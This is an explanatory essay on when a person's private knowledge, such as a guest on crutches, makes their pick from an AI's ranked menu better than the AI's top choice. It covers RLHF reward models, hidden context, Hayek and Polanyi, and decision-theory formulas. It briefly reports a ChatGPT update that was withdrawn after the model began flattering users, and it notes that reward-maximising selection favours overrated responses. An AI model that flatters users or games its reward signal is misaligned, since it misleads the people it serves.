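# When a person's private knowledge makes their choice among AI proposals better than the AI's own ranking

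## How an approval-trained system proposes and a person chooses

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for many things that have no single correct answer, like a gift idea for a colleague, a reply to a landlord or somewhere to eat. No program can check such an answer, so developers collect people's judgements of a model's output and train the model to produce more of what people prefer. The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Approval training is a plainer name for any training that pushes a model towards what human raters, or a model of those raters, prefer.

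An approval-trained assistant can act as a proposer by offering several answers and ranking them. These answers are the menu, and the one ranked first is the top pick. The chooser is the person who takes one answer from the menu for their own case. Taking any answer other than the top pick is an override. Whether an override improves the outcome depends largely on what the chooser knows that the proposer doesn't.

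Suppose someone asks an assistant to suggest a central, lively restaurant for a group dinner tonight. The assistant proposes three and describes the entrance to each. Its first choice is a popular place up a flight of stairs, with no lift. Its second is a ground-floor bistro with slightly worse reviews, and its third is a quiet ground-floor restaurant that is a longer trip for most of the group. The person choosing knows that one guest has been on crutches since this morning, but nobody has told the assistant.

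### How raters' comparisons become a ranking

Approval training starts with a model that has learned to predict text and that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers train it further because good examples are expensive to write and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response. Most people find it far easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one, so raters read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. In one pair from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The rater preferred a response that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source over one that named Jacob Zuma.

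From thousands of these pairs developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A leads by 1, it wins about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88 per cent. Developers adjust the network until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

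The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The scores rank responses to the same prompt but don't measure how good any of them is. In *Rufus-Air*, a published training recipe from Amazon (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the reward model gave an average score of 12.08 to responses that raters had rejected in one dataset and −4.23 to responses that raters had chosen in another. The paper cautions against reading anything into this comparison.

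Developers can use the reward model for further training. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Unchecked, this drives the model towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point. The model π then maximises

average r(x, y) − τ × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this stage, KL is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/τ). Probability climbs steeply with reward, so steeply that an 80–20 split among raters can become near-certainty in the output, as Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

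Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use the reward model. The developer leaves the assistant unchanged, draws n responses to the prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Keeping the best three in order would give a ranked menu. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula.

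Developers train current assistants on several signals, and approval is one of them. For mathematics and code, they increasingly use rewards that a program can compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be made so. In the eight-stage Amazon recipe, training against a learned reward model comes last and serves the open-ended quality that no checker can score. In commercial systems, the cycle repeats with fresh preference data and new reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Assistants still rely heavily on learned approval for questions such as which of three restaurants suits a group.

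### What the ranking averages over

The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response. Its score for a restaurant estimates how well raters would receive that suggestion given the words of the request. The score averages over whatever the request leaves out, and how this averaging happens depends on who does the rating.

Paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's requests. They read the prompt but know nothing about the person who wrote it, so they have to judge for someone they imagine. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) give the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness reads well but could be a bad answer for someone with high blood pressure. They drew 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare language models, and three models agreed that 1,881 of them needed further context.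 Giving evaluators plausible context changed their judgements enough to reverse which model came out ahead for some pairs.

Studies of health advice give the clearest measure of how much a rating changes when the judge knows about the person asking. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected real ChatGPT histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A second language model graded the health replies for safety, once in isolation and once with a profile of what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that passed in isolation were rated high-risk with the profile, while only 6 to 10 per cent of those flagged in isolation were then rated acceptable. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had run a similar test with invented users and found that the effect depended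 on the user's circumstances. For users in secure circumstances, the grade given without that information was about right, or slightly harsh. For highly vulnerable users, the grade fell from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale when the judge knew their circumstances. Both studies use a language model as judge and grade safety rather than approval, but they suggest that a rating made without knowing the user is misleading for people who differ from the user the judge imagines.

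Actual users are better placed to judge a response because they know their own circumstances. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals (the company withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people). But when a thumbs-down reflects something in the user's day, the training data includes the rating without that reason.

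In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but doesn't reach the reward model. They prove that when there is hidden context, the scores from a Bradley–Terry fit rank options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to an alternative, regardless of how strongly they prefer it.

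Their illustration is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would mildly prefer to read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For customers who qualify, the information may determine whether they can afford to study. If 80 per cent of customers are well-off, other content wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, which the formula converts into a reward lead of about 1.4. The lead stays at 1.4 no matter how much the grant is worth to the remaining 20 per cent.

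Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted order will match the order of average benefit if hidden circumstances change each option's benefit independently and with the same distribution. Crutches break that condition because they greatly reduce the benefit of the upstairs restaurant and barely affect the two at street level. Even a ranking by true average benefit might not help tonight's group. Few groups that send this request include anyone on crutches, so the upstairs restaurant could well have the highest average. It would then be the best guess based on the request alone, but it may still be the wrong choice for these guests.

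The AI's top pick can also be wrong for reasons other than not knowing the person's circumstances. Liu and colleagues point out that picking the highest score favours responses the reward model has overrated, and that drawing more samples makes such a response easier to find. The human ratings may also be unreliable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from the data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A person with good general judgement might spot such faults and choose better than the AI without any private knowledge, so a study that credits private knowledge with an improvement has to rule this out.

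### Untrained, untold, or a matter of taste

When people say that an AI "doesn't know" something, they may mean that the fact is missing from its training data, such as the name of a restaurant that opened last week. The assistant gets the fact as soon as it searches the web or someone types it in, so knowing it often gives the person choosing only a brief advantage.

The system may lack a relevant fact because nobody has told it. For example, a restaurant assistant may not know that one of tonight's guests is using crutches. Its training data contain enough about crutches and stairs for it to connect the two once someone mentions the crutches. Private situational knowledge is a fact about a particular person, place or moment that appears neither in the training data nor in anything the proposer has received, whether through the request, stored conversations or connected documents.

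By that test, an ulcer that a user mentioned to ChatGPT last month is not private. In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user's history usually contained the information needed to avoid harm. The model adapted its tone and content to the user but not its safety behaviour. Developers can work on this failure to use available information without the chooser's help.

Standing taste is a person's lasting likes and dislikes, such as a preference for Italian food or a hatred of loud rooms. Because it recurs, a system can learn it from the past. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used typical material: a few sentences from each participant on how an AI should behave, a demographic profile, and the person's ratings of responses to their own prompts. They gave this to a model either as a written description in the prompt or as a set of learned numbers tied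 to the user's identity. Two years after giving their ratings, 530 of the participants came back to try the results.

No record of that kind, however rich, could contain an injury from this morning. Some methods of building profiles would discard the injury even if the user had mentioned it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, for instance, refined their extraction step until it kept lasting traits and dropped one-off events and plans. For a reward model that receives neither, a user's taste and a fact about the user's day are both missing inputs, and the theory of hidden context treats them alike. More history helps with taste, but accounting for the crutches requires a message today or a decision by someone who knows about them.

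### Two baselines for a better choice

To judge whether the chooser picked better, we can compare the pick with two baselines. The uninformed top pick is the option the proposer ranks first when it has only the original request. In the dinner example, that is the restaurant upstairs. The informed top pick is the option the proposer ranks first after the chooser mentions the crutches. That might be the bistro, or a fourth restaurant that wasn't among the original proposals.

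If a person's choice beats the AI's uninformed top pick, that shows their private fact was useful. Choosing by hand was the best way to use the fact only if the choice also beats the AI's informed top pick, because typing the fact in one sentence might have worked as well or better. Malaviya and colleagues tested both situations. In one, models answered without context and evaluators judged with it, which shows what an uninformed answer misses. In another, both had the context, which tests how well a model adapts once it has the facts.

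The AI's top pick can fall short even when the AI has information about the user. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each prompt, chosen either because professionals considered them relevant to safety or because users said they would be likely to disclose them. Neither selection fully closed the gap between grades given without knowledge of the user and grades given with it. Chang and colleagues found a related limit in training. Their reward model could not reliably judge whether a response satisfied a complex set of constraints, so they kept such prompts out of the approval stage and trained that skill separately.

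For its top pick to be informed, the proposer also has to learn the private fact. It could ask, but approval training may discourage that. Raters usually judge a reply on the conversation so far, without seeing what a clarifying question would have led to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why models tend to assume one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it. If they are right, an assistant that hasn't been told about access needs will tend to name a restaurant straight away, and the crutches will come up only if the chooser thinks to mention them.

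## Hayek's argument for the person on the spot

An assistant that recommends a restaurant without knowing about the crutches is much like an official who sets a factory's output from a distant capital. In the 1930s and 1940s, economists argued about whether such officials could run an economy well. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner thought that a planning board with enough information could. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek replied that no board could ever have that information. Writers on AI still cite the essay when they argue about which decisions people should keep for themselves.

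### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek distinguishes scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He accepts that a panel of well-chosen experts may hold the best scientific knowledge available. Knowledge of circumstances is harder to gather because each person has only a little of it. For example, one person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a warehouse holds surplus stock. A shipper makes a living from knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent from knowing about temporary opportunities.

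This knowledge gives almost everyone an advantage over everyone else in some decisions, and it doesn't depend on intelligence or training. The shipper may know far less about ships than a naval engineer does and still be the only person who knows the hold is empty.

Hayek argues that a central authority would receive these facts as statistics. Compiling statistics means counting items as the same although they differ in location, quality and other details, in ways that may matter to a particular decision. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, add the example of logs in scattered woodpiles. Knowing the total number of logs doesn't help anyone find fuel during a shortage. A reward model's score has a similar defect when it averages over dinner groups with and without a guest on crutches.

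Circumstances also change faster than a board can act. Hayek argues that national totals look steady because people make adjustments every day, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. If those suppliers had to report to the capital and wait for orders, they would often act too late. Hayek concludes that the final decision should rest with the people who learn of a change directly and know what resources they have for dealing with it.

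Hayek adds that this solves only part of the problem, because the "man on the spot" knows too little about the rest of the economy to fit his decisions into it. Prices supply the missing information in compact form. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users have a reason to use less. They needn't know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Hayek's person on the spot therefore relies on prices as well as local knowledge.

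Hayek's remark about statistics has aged worst. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a passage quoted by the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2015), called it a mystification, at least for regulation, because statistical information can take account of time and place. Hayek had in mind statistics that add unlike things together, but a modern database can record each ship's position and free space separately. Jensen and Meckling had already argued that people can always send a particular fact to headquarters, but should do so only if the better decision is worth the expense. Computerised reservation systems made it worth the expense for empty airline seats, which are similar to Hayek's half-empty steamers.

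Sunstein has since compared algorithms to Hayek's planners in *The use of algorithms in society*. He argues that algorithms generally reduce bias and noise but sometimes fail for lack of data, for instance when an outcome depends on context, timing, mood or local knowledge. He considers it unresolved how much additional data would help.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The knowledge in Hayek's examples is mostly easy to state. The shipper, for instance, could write down the name of the steamer. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was interested in knowledge that people couldn't write down even with unlimited time. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with skills such as cycling. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and may have an entirely wrong theory of how they do it. Similarly, we can recognize a familiar face at a glance, but any description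 we give would usually fit millions of other people.

Polanyi argues that we rely on details while attending to the whole they form. A doctor attends to the disease while relying on many small signs, some too slight to notice alone. Concentrating on the details can spoil the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

Polanyi describes how the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only after investigators showed him a film of the man walking about. Choosing from a menu of proposals also works by recognition. A tenant who asks an assistant for three draft replies to a landlord may see at once that one has the right tone, even though they couldn't have specified it in the request. The menu lets the tenant use this knowledge, provided that the drafts differ in tone.

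Polanyi accepts that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Studies of movement, he grants, can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, though never the whole skill. Researchers now use AI for a similar purpose. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer what experts rely on from their behaviour and write it out as concrete steps for novices. The method needs a record of the experts' decisions, and a tenant who has met the landlord twice has no such record.

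*Hivemind* (2026) describes a design for AI agents that share knowledge within an organisation. Drawing on the sociologist Harry Collins, it argues that the system can store traces of some of the contextual know-how people reveal when they work with it, but can't capture bodily skill or knowledge that belongs to a whole community. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether a language model can have tacit knowledge of its own, a dispute that *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) surveys. But even if a model had plenty of tacit knowledge about landlords, that wouldn't give it this tenant's feel for their own landlord.

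### What carries over from an economy to a menu

Hayek compared central planning with markets, and a menu from an AI assistant is neither. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates a diagnosis in his essay from an institutional claim. The diagnosis is that relevant knowledge is dispersed, tied to situations and often too short-lived to centralise. That applies almost unchanged to the dinner, where the chooser knows about the crutches and the proposer doesn't. The institutional claim, that a society must therefore decentralise its decisions, needs a new argument before it can be applied to a menu.

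Scale is the most important difference between Hayek's board and an AI assistant. The board would have had to collect and combine reports from millions of people about facts that changed daily, while an assistant planning one dinner needs one sentence from one person. Hayek's wording allows for this. He writes that others can use a person's unique information only if they leave the decision to that person or make it with the person's active cooperation, and typing "one of us is on crutches" is active cooperation.

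Unlike a planner's order, a menu also leaves the decision with the person on the spot. The proposer's ranking then works roughly as prices do in a market, summarizing things the chooser can't see, but it is a poorer signal. The price of tin moves because people who know a mine has closed act on that knowledge. An approval-trained ranking reflects how raters responded to similar answers in the past, so it stays the same when a restaurant's kitchen closes early tonight, unless that news reaches the assistant some other way.

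Markets also help select who decides. Jensen and Meckling argue that people with valuable knowledge buy the right to decide when moving that right costs less than moving the knowledge. They criticise Hayek for assuming, without discussing how, that the right people get decision rights and use them properly. A person choosing a restaurant hasn't bought the right to choose. They have it because it is their dinner, and they may know nothing useful that the assistant doesn't. If so, Hayek's argument doesn't support their overriding the assistant. Useful private knowledge can be unevenly spread even among professionals. According to a passage by Sunstein in Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025), algorithms outperform 90 per cent of judges in bail decisions but lose to the top tenth, who seem to use information that the algorithms lack.

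Jensen and Meckling's framing fits a single choice better than Hayek's. They hold that the person who decides should have the relevant knowledge, so one can either give the decider that knowledge or let the person who has it decide. The chooser can tell the assistant about the crutches and accept its new top pick, or say nothing and pick the bistro.

Jensen and Meckling explain why passing on knowledge often takes more effort than it seems to in hindsight. After a decision goes wrong, it is obvious that someone could easily have passed on the critical fact. But that person would have had to know beforehand which fact would be critical. Without that foresight, they would have to pass on everything that might matter, most of which nobody would ever use, and any estimate of the effort should cover all of it.

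The organiser of the dinner knows who has to leave by nine, who isn't speaking to whom, who has a cold and what everyone ate last week. Writing all this down for the assistant would take longer than choosing a restaurant. But reading the assistant's list of restaurants can reduce how much the organiser needs to write. On seeing that the popular place is up a flight of stairs, the organiser remembers that one guest is on crutches, and can tell the assistant in one sentence. The organiser then needs a reason to choose by hand other than the time it would take to explain.

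### Whether AI can now gather local knowledge

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most developed argument that AI weakens Hayek's case. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. A café is productive only when combined with what its manager knows about the neighbourhood. As long as the manager can't pass this knowledge on, Hayek's conclusion follows from incentives. It is better for the manager to own the café, because an owner gains more from learning about the neighbourhood and headquarters' incentives stay the same.

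Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that AI turns the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own. Central ownership is now certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. The other quantity, α, compares what the manager's effort adds without headquarters to what it adds with headquarters' help. If α is 0.2, joint direction has to make effort more than 60 per cent more productive. For N cafés, of which headquarters has the capacity to process K, the condition becomes

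λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.49 if headquarters can process five of them and about 1.24 if it can process all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, which makes central control easier to justify.

One group's choice of where to have dinner gains little from being coordinated with other groups' choices, so λ is close to 1 and the inequality fails unless α is close to zero. The inequality is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, so central control could still be better in the model for other reasons, such as a particularly valuable investment by headquarters. For a menu, the important part of the paper is its premise that AI can move local knowledge at all.

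To support that premise, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how AI digitises archives and operational records, extracts know-how from traces such as transcripts and eye movements, and finds patterns that no person could have listed. A shopkeeper might once have known more than a distant executive about surplus stock or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that Walmart's analysis of its sales data can reverse that advantage. They also describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used an expert system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

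These cases show companies moving decisions to the centre, but they include no comparison of the results with what the shop managers would have chosen. They also come from businesses that record every sale, and mostly concern things that recur, such as a lasting taste for peppermint ice cream, which past purchases reveal.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that models trained on past data can fail in rare situations, and that a person who is present may read a face or a voice better. They also concede that predictions work less well for unusual preferences, that privacy law can stop companies from pooling data, and that local decisions may be better in turbulent periods. They expect such cases to account for a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

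In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI can make tacit knowledge portable but questions which direction it will move. He points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge sits at headquarters, such as knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes headquarters' skills widely available, an independent restaurant owner can forecast demand without joining a chain. An assistant that offers a set of proposals fits this description, because it brings general knowledge to someone who already has the local facts.

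Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, defended Hayek's view of dispersed knowledge in Project Syndicate in June 2023, two years before Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper. He argued that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with such knowledge, and that putting one authority in charge would be dangerous even if it could. Part of his case rests on Hayek's remark about statistics, which is weak support because a language model can read the sentence "one of us is on crutches" without anyone turning it into a statistic. His stronger point is that Hayek's essay concerns adaptation to change, and so the creation of information as well as its use. For example, no system could have learned of the guest's injury before the guest fell this morning.

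His more recent work assumes more capable AI. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model AI agents whose recommendations fit a person's own context and replace the person's effort to learn about it. The model assumes that agents can do this, so the paper isn't evidence that they can. In the model, people who investigate their own circumstances also add a little to general knowledge. If accurate advice leads them to stop, that knowledge can eventually vanish, even while the personal advice remains good.

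Thinking Machines, the AI company that Mira Murati leads, cited Hayek and Polanyi in its July 2026 mission statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The statement describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and argues that gathering it for a central AI runs into the same difficulty as central planning. Its examples are a chef working on a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging a display. It makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and there is no hidden knowledge. The exception is helpful for judging overrides, because a person who rejects an AI's choice of restaurant may well know something private about the guests, while a chess player has no private facts about the board.

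Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is concentrating on customisation, and its platform lets organisations adapt models for their own use. There may also be an interest on the other side, since Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's workshop slides (2025) list OpenAI among Hitzig's affiliations. Thinking Machines' proposed remedy also means that the company concedes a good deal to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, because a restaurant that trains a model on its chefs' know-how has moved some of that know-how out of the chefs' heads. The remaining disagreement is largely about who should own and control the result. A model that the restaurant trained last month would also contain nothing about today's delivery of fish.

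In *Agents Cross the Hayekian Frontier*, Ronak Upadhyaya accepts Hayek's account of local knowledge but denies that only people can acquire it. The essay describes agents that work inside one person's files, one law firm's documents or one company's customer service. Over time, such an agent learns which precedents a partner favours or which wording calms that company's customers, although nobody has written these things down. The essay gives no measurements, and almost everything it describes is a recurring habit. An agent with access to messages and calendars could also learn about single events, such as an accident this morning if the guest texted about it.

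An agent with access to a record may not use it. A model can reason only over what fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so someone or something has to select from the records. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) treats this selection as the main problem in supplying agents with an organisation's knowledge. Even a fact that the model has may go unused, as in much of the unsafe health advice that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined.

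### Four reasons a fact stays private

The benefit of better data access depends on why the assistant lacks the fact. Sometimes the event is too recent. At four o'clock, a couple asks the assistant for a restaurant. At five the babysitter cancels, and they now need somewhere that welcomes a toddler. Better access removes most of this problem, because an assistant that reads the babysitter's message can learn of the change within seconds, but it can't help before the event has been recorded. People's wishes can also change while they look at the options, and no record contains a wish that those options have just prompted. *User Learning, "Sticky Information," and User-Based Design* (von Hippel, 1995) describes a similar process, in which users' needs change quickly as they learn.

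Many facts go unsaid because nobody thinks to mention them. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to suggest a leaving present for a colleague, and its top pick is a bottle of wine. The person has known for months that the colleague gave up alcohol last year, but didn't think to say so. If an old message mentions it, an assistant with access to the person's messages can take it into account, provided it finds the message and connects it with the wine. If the colleague mentioned it only over lunch, access to records doesn't help. The assistant might still learn this by asking, though that depends on whether people tell such systems what matters.

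Better access to information helps only partly when people can't put their knowledge into words. The tenant may have dealt with the landlord for six years and sense that a formal letter would cause offence. A model might infer the same thing from six years of emails, but it has nothing to work from if the two have mostly talked on the doorstep. Cameras and microphones could capture some of those conversations, but the system would still have to learn what this landlord's silences mean. Lenders face a similar difficulty with what they call soft information, the impressions of a borrower that are hard to record as data.

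A person may also withhold a fact they could easily state. Suppose the organiser of the dinner knows that one guest has lost their job and can't afford the popular restaurant, but has promised not to tell anyone. An assistant that could read the guest's bank statements might discover this anyway, but only by going against the guest's wishes, and privacy law may forbid it. Sunstein likewise lists preferences that people conceal or falsify among the things algorithms may fail to identify. With a menu of proposals, the organiser can use the fact and still keep the promise by picking the cheaper bistro without giving a reason.

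## When a private fact changes the best choice

An organiser who knows that one guest is on crutches, or short of money, can pick the bistro without telling the assistant why. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives a way to calculate how much better that pick is than the assistant's first choice. It also shows when knowing a true and important fact doesn't improve the choice, and when acting on it does harm.

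### The value of choosing

Write u(i) for how good option i turns out to be, and s for what the chooser privately knows. The proposer doesn't have s, so its top pick stays the same whatever s is. The chooser can estimate E(u(i) | s), the average benefit of option i in cases that share the private fact, and take the option with the highest estimate. Averaged over everything the chooser might know, the value of choosing is

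V = E[max over the menu of E(u(i) | s)] − E[u(top pick)].

V can't be negative for a chooser who estimates correctly. The menu includes the top pick, so whatever s is, the best option on the menu is at least as good.

Suppose the upstairs restaurant scores 80, the bistro 76 and the quiet restaurant 70, where each score is the average benefit across all groups that send this request. For a group with someone on crutches, the upstairs restaurant is worth 20 and the other two keep their scores. Picking the bistro instead therefore gains that group 76 − 20 = 56. If one group in ten has such a guest, the gain averages 5.6 per dinner, since the other nine accept the top pick and gain nothing.

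With these figures, the upstairs restaurant is worth about 86.7 to groups that can manage the stairs, because 0.9 × 86.7 + 0.1 × 20 = 80. If it were worth only 80 to those groups, its average across all groups would fall to 74, and the bistro should rank first. An approval-trained proposer might still put the upstairs restaurant on top, because nine groups in ten prefer it and a Borda count doesn't measure how much the tenth group loses. V would still be 5.6, but only 3.6 of it would come from private knowledge about the crutches. Someone who knew nothing about the guests could gain the other 2 per dinner by always picking the bistro.

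Some researchers measure only that second amount. *ComplLLM* (2026), which trains language models to find useful signals for decisions such as radiology diagnoses, takes the best payoff attainable with both a recommendation and an extra signal and subtracts the best payoff attainable with the recommendation alone. That baseline already allows for correcting the recommendation's known faults, so the difference comes only from the signal. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a similar quantity for any decision-maker, whether a person, an AI system or a team of both. It presents this quantity as a best case, so real decision-makers may gain less from what they know.

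### Facts that gain nothing, and facts better told

Suppose everyone in the group is exhausted and will enjoy any restaurant 15 points less. The scores become 65, 61 and 55. The group will enjoy the evening much less, but the order hasn't changed, so the top pick is still the best choice. A fact about one restaurant can also be too small to matter. If the organiser knows that the upstairs restaurant's kitchen is slow on Tuesdays, and this lowers its score by 3 points, that restaurant still leads the bistro by 1.

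A private fact helps a person choose only if it changes which option is best. Knowing the circumstances can also change what a person looks for in an option. When Malaviya and colleagues gave evaluators context, the evaluators relied less on surface qualities such as style.

The private fact may also leave the best choice on the menu unchanged. If all three restaurants are upstairs, they are worth 20, 16 and 10 to tonight's group. The assistant's top pick is still the best of them, so the organiser gains nothing by choosing personally. But if the organiser mentions the crutches, the assistant might find a step-free restaurant worth 74, which is 54 more than the top pick.

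Telling is always at least as good as choosing if it costs nothing and the proposer uses the fact properly. To see why, call the original menu M, and call M⁺ the set of options the proposer can consider once it knows s. M⁺ contains everything in M and possibly more. For every s, then,

max over M⁺ of E(u(i) | s) ≥ max over M of E(u(i) | s),

and averaging over s preserves the inequality.

Both conditions can fail. Telling may take effort or break a confidence. In the original example, where the bistro is worth 76 and the newly found restaurant 74, telling and choosing both lead to the bistro, so even a small drawback to telling makes choosing better. To use the fact properly, the proposer must estimate each option's benefit given the fact as accurately as the chooser would, and must still consider the original options. The message must also include everything the chooser would have used,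 which is impossible when a tenant has a sense of what will offend a landlord but can't put it into words.

How the recipient interprets a message also matters. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which an algorithm selects which facts to show a person. The best algorithm depends on whether the person also considers why those facts were selected, and one designed for people who do may confuse people who don't. An assistant could similarly misread a message about crutches to mean that nothing else about the group matters.

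### How large a lead a fact can overturn

The upstairs restaurant's 4-point lead is also evidence. It may reflect hundreds of reviews that the organiser hasn't read, so the organiser has to weigh the private fact against the lead.

A simple model shows how. The proposer's top pick leads an alternative by g points on average. What the chooser privately knows shifts the comparison by X points in the alternative's favour, or against it if X is negative. X follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation t, so a larger t means that private knowledge typically matters more. The alternative is better when X exceeds g, and switching to it then gains X − g. Averaged over all values of X, a chooser who switches only in those cases gains

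tφ(g/t) − gΦ(−g/t),

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x.

A chooser who ignores the ranking switches whenever X is above zero, as if the two options were otherwise equal. The average gain is then tφ(0) − g/2. For t = 10 the results are:

| Ranking gap g | How often the careful chooser overrides | Gain, weighing fact against ranking | Gain, ignoring the ranking |
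|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| 5 | 31% | 1.98 | 1.49 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.08 | −6.01 |

As the gap widens, careful overrides become rarer and each one gains less, about 8.0 points at a gap of 0 and 3.7 at a gap of 20. Stronger private knowledge raises the average gain considerably, from 1.98 to 5.73 when t doubles from 10 to 20 at a gap of 5.

Ignoring the ranking does no harm when the options are tied. But once g exceeds about 0.8t, someone who ignores it and relies on a true, relevant private fact does worse than someone who has no private knowledge and accepts the top pick.

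Private knowledge is often only an impression. Suppose the chooser sees X plus an error whose standard deviation is also 10. Half of the variance in these impressions then comes from X, so the best estimate of X is half the impression. With a gap of 5, the chooser should override the AI's ranking only when the impression favours the alternative by more than 10.

The same formula gives the gain if t is replaced with t²/√(t² + n²), where n is the standard deviation of the error. The new value is 7.07 here. The average gain falls from 3.99 to 2.82 when the options are tied, and from 1.98 to 1.00 at a gap of 5. At a gap of 20 it is close to zero. A chooser who doesn't allow for the error in the impression gains an average of only 0.84 at a gap of 5, and loses an average of 0.54 at a gap of 20.

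The bell curve suits knowledge that is usually worth a few points either way, but an injury is irrelevant to most dinners and decisive for a few. In the restaurant example, the upstairs restaurant's benefit varies between groups with a standard deviation of 20. If the bistro scored 60 instead of 76, the upstairs restaurant would lead by 20 points. Knowing about the crutches would still gain 40 points when it mattered, or an average of 4 per dinner. Under a bell curve with the same spread and the same lead, private knowledge would gain an average of 1.67. A large lead in the ranking is therefore a good reason to distrust a mild impression, but a weaker reason to disregard a rare fact that rules an option out.

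### The broken leg

Psychologists call this kind of fact a broken leg. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl imagined a statistical table showing that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should lower the estimate for this Friday to almost zero, however accurate the table has been. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives business examples, such as a supply shortage or a planned promotion missing from a sales forecast.

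Meehl is better known for showing that experts usually don't beat formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which prisoners in Illinois would violate parole by adding up 21 yes-or-no factors, and did at least as well as two prison psychiatrists. In a later analysis of 136 predictions, formulas were clearly better than experts in 46 per cent, roughly equal in 48 per cent and clearly worse in fewer than 6 per cent.

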